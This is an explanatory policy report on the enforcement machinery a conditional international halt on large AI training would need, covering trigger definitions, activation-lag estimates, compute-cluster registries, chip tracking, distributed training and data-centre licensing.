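# The enforcement machinery an AI training halt needs before it is triggered

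## What a conditional halt is and what has to happen after the trigger

A conditional halt is an agreement between governments to stop large-scale AI training if, and only if, a specified danger sign appears. It is one of the proposals for international control of advanced AI that researchers have published since 2023. Some of the others would limit AI development immediately. A conditional halt requires less of governments at the start, because they commit now but stop training only if the sign appears.

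A halt here means a binding government order to stop AI training above a set size. The trigger is the event or finding that makes the duty to halt binding. Until it occurs, that duty is a dormant obligation, agreed in law but without effect. Activation is the moment when the responsible body declares the trigger met. The chips do not stop automatically, so officials have to find, reach and check them. The activation lag is the time from activation until covered training has verifiably stopped. The standby apparatus is whatever governments build beforehand to shorten that lag (a list of sites, licences, inspectors, equipment, legal powers).

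### Compute, the quantity that a halt limits

Developers train an AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both happen on AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic AI needs. Compute is the processing work those chips do.

The unit of that work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. FLOP measure the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a chip or group of chips. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, and officials can express any mix of chips as a number of H100-equivalents. A compute cluster is a set of AI chips linked so they can work on one training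 run.

Dividing a training run's size by the cluster's speed gives the time the run takes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that wants a global halt, made this calculation for 16 H100s in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Assuming that each chip delivers about 10^15 useful FLOP/s, a run of 10^22 FLOP would take roughly a week and one of 10^24 would take two years. At the same efficiency, 10,000 chips would finish the larger run in about 28 hours. Governments can therefore concentrate on large clusters, and most proposals include a compute threshold, the training size or cluster speed above which a rule applies. The threshold is a rough proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls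 threefold every year, so a fixed threshold would let through more capable models each year.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The best-known conditional proposal comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs public debate to reduce the risk of human extinction. Its director, Otto Barten, set it out in Time in November 2024. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to a loss of human control. AI safety institutes, which several governments have created to test advanced models, would judge when AI was too close. A developer could still proceed if it showed a regulator that the yearly risk of loss of control was below, for example, 0.002%, the level he says society accepts for nuclear reactors.

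*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned the idea into a list of provisions. The institutes would set a compute threshold. Developers above it would submit their models to periodic audits during development, and the auditors would have access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the states would have to ensure that development paused. Cloud companies would report how much computing power each customer used. Inspections and tracking of chip sales would show whether states complied, and the states themselves would enforce the rules.

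In this design, only the pause waits for a trigger. The audits and reporting begin when the treaty does, so the signatories have some machinery from the first day. The list sets no deadline for a pause to take effect. Barten's 2024 version covers all potentially unsafe training in a country, while the 2025 provisions pause only the model that failed its audit. Pausing a single model takes one order to one developer, but a country-wide halt has to reach every operator above the threshold. Most of the standby machinery exists for that harder case.

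The main argument for making a halt conditional is that forecasts of AI progress differ. Some company heads and academics expect AI to match human ability within two or three years, while sceptics think it could take a decade. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an agreement restricting development only when serious threats are close works under either forecast.

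A conditional halt relies heavily on the test that triggers it. Scholefield and colleagues concede that the science of evaluating models is immature, and they quote the UK's own institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A trigger based on a passed test is therefore open to dispute just when governments need to act on it. Who runs the test also matters. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, only several bodies with similar functions. Each institute may be able to examine only its own country's models in depth, in which case the United States and China would each have to accept the other's findings about the other's models.

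### MIRI's off switch and its draft agreement

MIRI's *Summary* of its research paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* separates the capacity to stop from the decision to stop. The "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity shut down unsafe AI projects and confirm that none continues elsewhere. A "halt" is the use of that switch to impose a moratorium on the most advanced AI development. Governments might use it after a disaster they recognise as a warning, or they might decide not to wait for one. MIRI expects that the infrastructure could take years to build, but governments need not agree that a halt is necessary before they start. Where a halt is politically out of reach, MIRI recommends beginning with the off switch. *The Closing Window* (2026) also describes this capacity as an option worth preserving, so that major governments could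 restrain further development if they came to see it as unacceptably risky.

The off switch is, in effect, the standby apparatus, and a conditional treaty adds a rule for when to use it. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a trigger. They say that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities, and that a government that stops too late has a harder problem, because once a dangerous model exists it must control inference as well as training. They add that chips spread in the meantime and states may build secret facilities. Scholefield and colleagues reply, in effect, that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. If they are right, the choice is between a prepared halt after a warning and an unprepared one. The objections to waiting are still a strong case for an early trigger, and they apply equally to late preparation.

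Scher and colleagues wrote this kind of enforcement machinery into a draft treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition, and each holds a veto in its Executive Council. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval from inspectors of both countries, and smaller ones need none. All but the smallest clusters must be in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. The coalition also tracks new chips from the factory onwards and restricts research that would make small clusters dangerous.

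This draft is unconditional, and its prohibitions bind as soon as it enters into force. From that date, the parties have 120 days to locate and inventory their clusters, bring them into declared facilities, and submit a register of them. The authors describe such numbers as guesses that need further study. A conditional treaty may be activated years after it enters into force, so its drafters must choose which of the two dates starts the 120-day clock.

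### From the trigger to stopped chips

Someone must declare that the trigger has been met, know which operators and sites the halt covers, serve orders on them, get inspectors inside, stop the training runs, check that they stay stopped, and punish breaches. Governments can prepare some of these steps more fully than others.

Governments cannot declare a trigger in advance, but they can settle which finding counts, who makes it and who votes. Defining the finding is the hard part. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) saw no technological hurdle to setting compute thresholds, but judged that thresholds for dangerous capabilities still need significant effort. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the coalition's technical body may change the thresholds at once when delay would create a security risk, and the change lapses after thirty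 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A conditional treaty could copy this provision for speed, letting one official start the halt and asking governments to confirm it afterwards.

Officials can do nearly all the work of identifying the sites before the trigger by building a cluster registry, an official list of compute clusters with their location, size, owner and operator. Someone has to update the registry as owners buy and move chips, and it may still miss hidden capacity, meaning AI chips above the threshold that were never listed.

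A stop order is a legal order requiring a named operator or developer to stop covered training. Legislatures can create the power to issue one years ahead, and officials can keep the text and addresses on file, so that only signing and delivery remain after the trigger. Because the conditional treaty leaves enforcement to states, every signatory needs this power in its own law. A signatory without it would have to legislate during the lag after the trigger.

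Governments can also prepare for inspections before the trigger by hiring and training inspectors and granting them a right of entry, but the inspectors still have to travel to the sites afterward. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every declared site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

Stopping the training runs has to wait until the halt is activated, but should then be quick. Barnett and colleagues consider shutting down AI systems in data centres fairly straightforward technically, and operators can rehearse it. The state can also stop the runs by suspending a facility licence, the permit a large AI data centre needs to operate.

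How hard it is to check that training runs stay stopped depends on what the halt allows. If every chip is switched off, inspectors can see that for themselves, and the MIRI draft requires this wherever other methods give too little assurance. Most governments would want to keep inference running, however, because businesses and public services use it. The same chips can run both inference and training, so it is much harder to prove that a busy data centre is not training a model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals, including the conditional treaty, depend on technical mechanisms, such as on-chip meters, that do not yet exist at the standard governance needs. Governments can fund the development of these mechanisms before a halt is triggered.

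The law should set penalties before the trigger, because a penalty that operators learn of afterwards deters nobody, but punishment has to wait for a breach. The MIRI draft starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions against states that defy the agreement, and allows escalation up to disrupting a project.

### The activation lag, worked through

The table uses the 120 days to estimate how much time preparation saves. It compares a government that starts locating and consolidating clusters at activation with one that has already finished. Both governments already have their laws and inspectors in place, and every duration except the 120 days is an assumption.

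| Step | Work starts at activation | Work already done | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate, inventory and consolidate clusters | days 1–120 | before activation | deadline in the draft of Scher and colleagues |
| Serve stop orders | day 121 | day 1 | assumed: 1 day |
| Operators stop their runs | days 122–123 | days 2–3 | assumed: 2 days |
| Inspectors travel and enter | days 124–125 | days 4–5 | assumed: 2 days |
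| Inspectors count chips and confirm the stop | days 126–128 | days 6–8 | assumed: 3 days |
| Activation lag | 128 days | 8 days | |

Even if the assumed steps took twice as long, the gap between the columns would still be 120 days. Doing the work in a different order might narrow it. Scher and colleagues think that officials could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but that consolidation takes longer because the receiving sites may need new buildings. They sketch a variant in which parties declare and consolidate data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. With the same eight assumed days added, the lag would be 18 days for the largest sites, 48 for the next tier and still 128 for the rest, if the final deadline did not change. They warn that staging gives states more opportunity to hide chips. A government could also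 switch chips off where they are and move them later. On the other hand, the left-hand column is too favourable to an unprepared government, which would probably lack the inspectors and perhaps the necessary legal powers.

A lot of training can happen in these intervals. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assumed, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that ran until day 123 would perform about 10^27 FLOP after activation. That is ten times the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report a model. Under the 10-day variant, the cluster would stop on day 13, after about 10^26 FLOP. If it stopped on day 3, it would perform roughly 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still many times the limit in the MIRI draft.

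Law-abiding operators would stop when the order arrived, or sooner, but the lag is a problem between rivals. Scher and colleagues expect China to assume that the United States is hiding chips, and the United States to assume the same of China, so until inspectors report, each has a reason to keep its own runs going. Months matter because, as Anthropic (2026) estimates in *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months, about the span of those 120 days.

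The table leaves out some delays. Under the conditional treaty, the institutes audit models at intervals, so a dangerous ability could exist for weeks before anyone tests for it, and the vote on activation also takes time. Hidden capacity is the larger gap, because the eight days apply only to clusters in the registry. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares existing proposals and finds that they focus more on controlling known chips than on detecting the rest.

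## What a registry of compute clusters must contain and how complete it can be

A cluster registry shortens the activation lag only for the clusters that are in it, and only while the entries are current.

### What one entry records

From a good registry entry, an official knows whom to order to stop, where to send inspectors and how many chips they should find. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told companies with large clusters to report each one's location and total computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, published a draft rule on that basis in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Location and total computing power are the bare minimum. Inspectors cannot verify a total in operations per second by walking through a building, but they can count chips and read the labels. An entry therefore needs the model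 and number of the chips, ideally with serial numbers, so that inspectors can tell on a later visit whether the operator has moved or replaced any.

Officials also need the chip model to convert a count into H100-equivalents. The result depends on the number format, because chips run faster when they work with shorter numbers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts 16 H100s at about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and at twice that with 8-bit numbers. The American draft set its threshold at 10^20 operations per second without specifying a number format, so a company could have read it as 100,000 H100s or as 50,000.

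The next field records the links between chips. The draft counted machines as one cluster if a chain of connections faster than 300 gigabits per second joined them. According to figures Rahman cites, the average American home connection is about a thousand times slower. An entry should also list fast links to other sites, since a company can run several data centres as one. The bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips abroad accounts for this by applying its limit on computing power to one data centre or to several linked ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

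Power draw is the registry entry that outsiders can check most easily. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 megawatts (MW), or about 1 kilowatt each, so a site that declares 10,000 but draws 40 MW would need to explain the difference. The check is crude, because newer chips do more work per watt and other machines share the supply. *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes the technology site Tom's Hardware as calling it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from electricity use alone.

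The remaining fields name companies. One company may own the chips, another may operate the building, and a third, the tenant, may rent the computing power and do the training. Officials who know only the operator can have the whole hall switched off, but this also stops every other customer's work. If they also know the tenants, they can send the stop order to the company that is training.

Malaysia shows how hard the tenant field is to fill. In November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law under which data centres would disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He said that the government needed to know who was behind each site, and that 55 of 117 approved projects were running. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that later that month his ministry still had no details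 of the operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst, explained that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that confidentiality agreements bound most of them. Colocation companies, which rent out space and power for other people's machines, may not know who ultimately uses the chips. The duty to disclose chips would also cover only those under US export controls.

The bureau's November 2026 rule may produce some of this information. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence for the chips if it gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Exporters and data centres must also check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

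### Where to draw the line

Published proposals differ widely on how large a cluster must be before it is covered. MIRI's draft treaty would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for clusters of 10^17 FLOP/s or more. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would require one at 10^18 FLOP/s or more.

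A good way to compare clusters is by the time they need for a given training run. At half utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They reach 10^24 FLOP in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, and 10^26 FLOP in about 231 days. Scher and colleagues get 28 hours for the smaller run because they assume twice the useful speed. The table applies the same arithmetic to a cluster exactly at each threshold, with 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

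| Line | H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 | 16 kW | 4 years | about 400 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 100 | 100 kW | 231 days | 63 years |
| Aguirre | 1,000 | 1 MW | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| Smallest size that satellites find reliably | 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| US draft rule of 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

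MIRI's registration threshold is so low because its treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and enforcing that ban requires tracking clusters of a few dozen chips. *Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan forbid runs only above 10^27 FLOP and require licenses for runs from 10^25. A cluster at the *Narrow Path* registration threshold would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and one at Aguirre's would need 231 days.

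A conditional halt aimed at the largest training runs could start with a higher registration threshold. If the halt covered runs above 10^26 FLOP, a registry of everything above 10,000 H100-equivalents would include every site able to finish such a run on its own within about seven months. This coverage would not last if the FLOP needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. After two years, a run of about 10^25 FLOP would do what 10^26 does today, and 10,000 H100-equivalents would finish it in 26 days.

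A lower threshold also means more buildings to check. A 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is about the *Narrow Path* threshold. Most of those hold few or no AI chips, but someone would have to confirm which ones.

### How officials fill the registry

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide this into three tasks for governments: preventing prohibited use of chips at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips.

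Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be able to keep monitoring known sites and controlling the supply of new chips even if the compute threshold falls a long way. Inspectors can watch a known site and, as a last resort, have its power cut from a single point. New chips depend on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think enforcement will fail first on hidden capacity, because the smaller a site is, the more it resembles an ordinary building.

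Most entries would come from declarations. When an agreement begins, owners and operators would have to report what they have or face a penalty, and officials would use all other sources of information to check the declarations and look for gaps. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, and six include tracking of chip production.

Sales records are the best check on declarations. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It knows far less about where the chips are. Its separate catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers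 sites that house only about 15% of the total.

The 15% understates what a state could achieve, because Epoch AI worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, whereas a government can order a known owner to say where its chips are. For a halt, the 78% is more useful, because officials can serve an order on a company before they have all its addresses. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but it is very loose, at ten times the size of the cluster that would have fallen under the American draft rule.

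Satellite images help find the largest data centres, which need conspicuous cooling equipment. Joshua Clymer's satellite image classifier found every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to detect below that. Utility records also help, but a steady load of 10 MW could come from a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter. All three proposed entry thresholds are well below 10,000 H100-equivalents, Aguirre's by a factor of 10 and MIRI's by a factor of more than 600. For smaller clusters, a registry would therefore depend almost entirely on declarations, sales records and people who report what they know.

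Whistleblower programmes are cheap and need no new equipment. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would apply the same idea to illegal chip exports, and a government could extend it to undeclared clusters. Such a programme would work far better against companies than against a state project abroad, whose staff have little chance of safely reaching a foreign reporting office.

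Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They count only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards. They also examine only technical feasibility, and acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop enforcement before technical limits do. For a treaty between the United States and China, the most serious omission is probably how each government would verify that the other's registry is honest.

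### How quickly a registry goes out of date

Even a complete registry would become outdated without regular updates, because companies keep buying chips. If we assume that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, the stock six months ago was 2^-0.5, or 71%, of what it is today. A registry last updated then would miss about 29% of today's chips. Applied to Epoch AI's total, that is 5.9 million chips, more than the 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner. The registry would miss 18% if the stock grew 50% a year, and 42% if it tripled every year.

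More frequent updates narrow the gap. On the same assumption, a registry misses at most 16% if companies report every quarter and 6% if they report every month. The American draft rule had a better remedy. Each quarter, companies would have sent a notice covering any large cluster they expected to acquire or build in the next six months, and then answered detailed questions within 30 days, so an honest company's new cluster would have been on file before its chips arrived.

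The same arithmetic is a reason to start tracking chips when governments sign a conditional treaty. If the stock doubles yearly, half of all chips at any moment are less than a year old. A government that had recorded every new chip for one year before activation would know the origin of half the stock, and after three years 88%, if owners retired no chips in the meantime. Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that governments have to search for hidden capacity only once if every new chip goes straight into a monitored site.

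A factory record no longer shows where a chip is once its owner moves it. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported AI chips and then exported them again. Researchers have proposed location checks, in which a server at a known place sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area.

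According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which would make the Bureau of Industry and Security require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and senators put a companion version into their annual defence bill. The requirement would not cover chips that stay in the United States. It would also do little for chips already in use, since Rahman notes that manufacturers have not built location tracking into current hardware and cannot add it to many existing chips. That gap would close only as owners retire the chips they have now.

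### Training spread over many small sites

All the thresholds above assume that a large training run needs a large cluster. Rahman, who works at MIRI, examines whether this is still true. In distributed training, separate sites each train a copy of the model for a while and then combine their results. Newer methods have reduced the data exchanged enough for ordinary internet connections to carry it.

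Rahman modeled the cost and efficiency of such runs, including a demanding case in which every site stays below MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and the run lasts no more than two years. He estimates that $1.6 million of hardware would be enough to pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft. Passing 10^25, a threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take about $31 million, and passing 10^26, the level at which California's law on advanced AI applies, about $3.8 billion.

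Distributed training is a problem for a treaty with a very low limit, but much less of one for a halt on the largest runs. Its cost rises about twentyfold between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and more than a hundredfold between 10^25 and 10^26. Much of the computation is also wasted, because the copies of the model diverge during training and each site can hold only a model of limited size. By Rahman's estimate, a distributed run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model no better than an efficient run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site.

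Rahman's estimates go well beyond published results. The largest published run of the type he models used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the key efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies, which he extrapolates by a factor of up to 250. He also assumes that the developer never runs short of training data. He considers it well established that distributed runs can cross the existing and proposed thresholds, but treats the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP as uncertain. He adds that developers currently have no commercial reason to pay the extra cost, though a restriction could give them one.

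His main remedy is to register chips wherever they are. A distributed run wastes computing power and needs more chips in total than a concentrated one, so a registry that covers most chips would be hard to evade. He rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states. He also proposes that MIRI's draft should count memory as well as speed, since a site's memory limits the size of model it can hold. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to register. He estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by about half and require roughly five times as many sites, which would give whistleblowers and inspectors more chances to detect it.

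The objection therefore applies to a registry that lists only clusters above a certain speed, but mostly not to one that tracks individual chips. Under a conditional halt, a distributed run already under way when the halt is triggered would also be missing from a list of large clusters, so nobody would send its operator a stop order.

### The registries governments have tried

The United States came closest to a registry made for this purpose. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing the most powerful models. A draft rule that September would have turned the survey into confidential quarterly reports. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. A registry of the very largest clusters would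 therefore have required very little work from industry.

It ended in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded Biden's order before the bureau had made the rule final, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Another order that month required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The bureau had relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry, so a later president could try the same route for as long as Congress keeps that law in force.

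Most of the other efforts concern energy. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report data such as energy and water use to a European database each year. Five hundred kilowatts can power about 500 H100s, so the database covers smaller sites than Aguirre's threshold would, but it contains no chip counts.

On 27 November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, proposed a yearly survey of data centres of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the expected number of filers at 1,400. Comments are open until 26 January 2027.

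Proposals in Congress set the threshold much higher. H.R. 9183, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would require every AI data centre above 50 MW, enough for about 50,000 H100-equivalents, to report its environmental effects each year to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency would publish the reports, apart from confidential business information, and could fine an operator whose report was six months late. The bill sets no amount for the fine and provides no extra funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced it in June 2026, and it was still in committee in late November. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic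 majority. A draft U.S. Senate amendment on Senator Dick Durbin's website has a lower threshold, 25 MW, for yearly reports to the states on energy and water.

Energy reports would give officials a list of sites, with the operator and power use of each. Officials would need other sources for the number of chips, the links between them and the tenants. The proposed 1 MW survey would cover sites a tenth the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably find. A government preparing for a halt could use it to choose which operators to question first, provided the survey's confidentiality terms let enforcement officials see the answers.

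## Licensing data centres so that permission can be withdrawn

A registry shows officials where the large clusters are, but it commits owners only to keeping their entries up to date. A facility licence adds conditions on how the site may run. Without licensing, operating a large AI data centre is lawful until a government forbids it, so officials activating a halt would have to impose and justify a new prohibition on each operator. A licensing regime makes it unlawful to operate without a permit, and operators accept the permit's terms before anyone knows whether a halt will come. If those terms list activation of the halt as a ground for suspension, officials can suspend a permit without showing that the operator did anything wrong.

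### The conditions a halt would rely on

The operator would have to admit inspectors at short notice and let them count the chips. Without that right, inspectors might need a warrant for each building, and every day of delay would allow more training.

The site would also need meters on its power supply and records of how heavily its chips are working. These have to start well before a halt, so that inspectors know what normal operation looks like. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the largest data centres send auditors detailed but anonymised usage reports. To check these reports, auditors could send coded questions to chips picked at random, an idea he takes from a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unannounced training run. The test shows only whether the chip is in use, so it protects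 trade secrets but cannot distinguish training from inference.

A shutdown plan sets out who stops which machines, in what order, and where essential services move in the meantime. Operators would have to rehearse it. A drill shows how long a stop takes, so officials would not have to guess when they estimate the activation lag.

Requiring operators to report new tenants would keep the registry's list of customers current and close the gap that confidentiality agreements left in Malaysia. If operators needed a licence that requires disclosure before they could open, they would have to write disclosure into their contracts from the start.

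The last condition is consent to suspension. The licence would specify who may suspend it, what must stop and by when, and would allow appeals only after the site has stopped. The operator would need matching terms in its contracts with tenants, or they could sue it for obeying a suspension. Waiting for licences to expire would be too slow. If licences ran for a year and their renewal dates were spread evenly, the average site would have six months left at activation, and the last would stop after a year.

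A licence could also grant two separate permissions, one to run the chips and one to use them for training above the compute threshold. When the halt is triggered, officials could suspend only the permission to train, so hospitals and banks that use the site for inference would keep their service. If inspectors cannot tell whether training has stopped, officials would have to suspend both permissions.

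### Facility, operator, developer or run

Governments could license the building, the company that runs it, the company that trains models in it, or each training run. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan both propose one licence for the cluster and another for any run of 10^25 FLOP or more.

Belfield concentrates on the developer and the run. A developer would first have to notify the government before a very large run. Later it would also have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for their plants, and external assessors would comment on it. Eventually a regulator would approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Governments would halt runs that broke the rules. To make developers take part, they would allow only those that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers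 of advanced chips. The threat of being denied chips is strong against a company that needs to expand, but much weaker against one that already owns enough for the run it wants.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments stop training above a compute threshold. One option comes close to licensing operators, since only authorised parties or automatic controls could run clusters above a set size. The paper also proposes offline licensing, which builds the permission into the chip.

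| What governments license | Proposed by | What a suspension stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre | all work in the building, or only training if the licence separates them | training spread over sites below the threshold |
| Operator | Al Ramiah and colleagues | every large cluster the company runs | a tenant that moves to another operator |
| Developer | Belfield | the company's large training runs, wherever it rents chips | a developer that never applied |
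| Single run | *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre, Belfield | one run, while inference continues | a run that nobody declared |

Licensing training runs takes the least paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected at most 15 American companies to exceed its reporting thresholds, and Belfield expects a company to attempt a frontier run only once or twice a year, so a regulator might handle about 30 applications annually. Licensing every facility above 10 MW could cover several hundred sites worldwide, or more than a thousand. But officials cannot suspend a licence that a secretive developer never requested. They would discover an unlicensed run through the meters and inspectors that come with a facility licence. A conditional halt therefore needs facility licences most, and run licences mainly add a precise list of what to stop first.

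### Moving clusters to where inspectors can reach them

MIRI's draft treaty goes further than licensing data centres in their current locations. It would require owners to move clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to declared sites that inspectors can reach from an international airport within 12 hours.

Most large data centres would probably meet the travel rule easily. At an average of 60 kilometres an hour, 12 hours of driving covers 720 kilometres, and few large sites are likely to be that far from an international airport. The right of entry matters more than the distance, because an owner's refusal to open the gate would cause a longer delay than the drive.

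The burden falls on owners of small clusters. AI chips commonly come in servers of eight, so a university department with three H100 servers has 24 chips and is over the limit. It would have to send at least one server to a declared facility, have its own building declared and monitored, or give up some chips. If it moved the servers, its researchers would use them remotely and send any private data off site. Inspectors benefit because watching a few hundred large buildings takes far fewer people than watching thousands of server rooms.

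If 1% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted had to move, and each drew 1 kilowatt, the receiving sites would need about 200 MW of spare power and cooling capacity, equivalent to ten 20 MW data centres. At 5%, they would need a gigawatt. The draft allows 120 days for the move. Unless that capacity is already available, many owners would have to switch their chips off and wait.

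A conditional treaty could spread the move of chips into licensed sites over years by requiring only new chips to go there. At the growth rate assumed for the registry, 88% of all chips would be in licensed sites after three years, even if no old chips were moved. A halt limited to runs above 10^26 FLOP would require even fewer moves, because clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents are already in large, specialised buildings.

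Consolidation also carries political risks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that their agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian misuse. Gathering a country's chips into a few monitored buildings also makes it easier for the government to seize them.

### Rules that can cut a data centre's electricity

None of the main permits that data centres need today depends on what their chips compute. In the United States, state and local authorities decide on zoning and siting. Once a site is open, the most direct public control over it is usually through its electricity supply.

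Texas has gone furthest in making data centres' power supply interruptible. Senate Bill 6 of 2025 covers customers that demand 75 MW or more. That is enough power for about 75,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month at half utilisation. Before such a customer connects after 31 December 2025, equipment must be in place that can cut its demand when a power shortage forces utilities to disconnect customers. As an emergency approaches, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, may also order a site with enough backup generation either to reduce its demand or to switch to its own generators.

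The physical switch needed for a halt will therefore exist at the largest new sites in Texas, but no one is allowed to use it to stop AI training. To permit that, the legislature would have to add a declared trigger to the grounds for cutting a site off. It would also have to remove the option of switching to generators, which lets a site continue its training run. The equipment rule would still not cover older sites. In August 2026 Texas also paused connection approvals, which keeps planned sites off the grid but does not affect those already connected.

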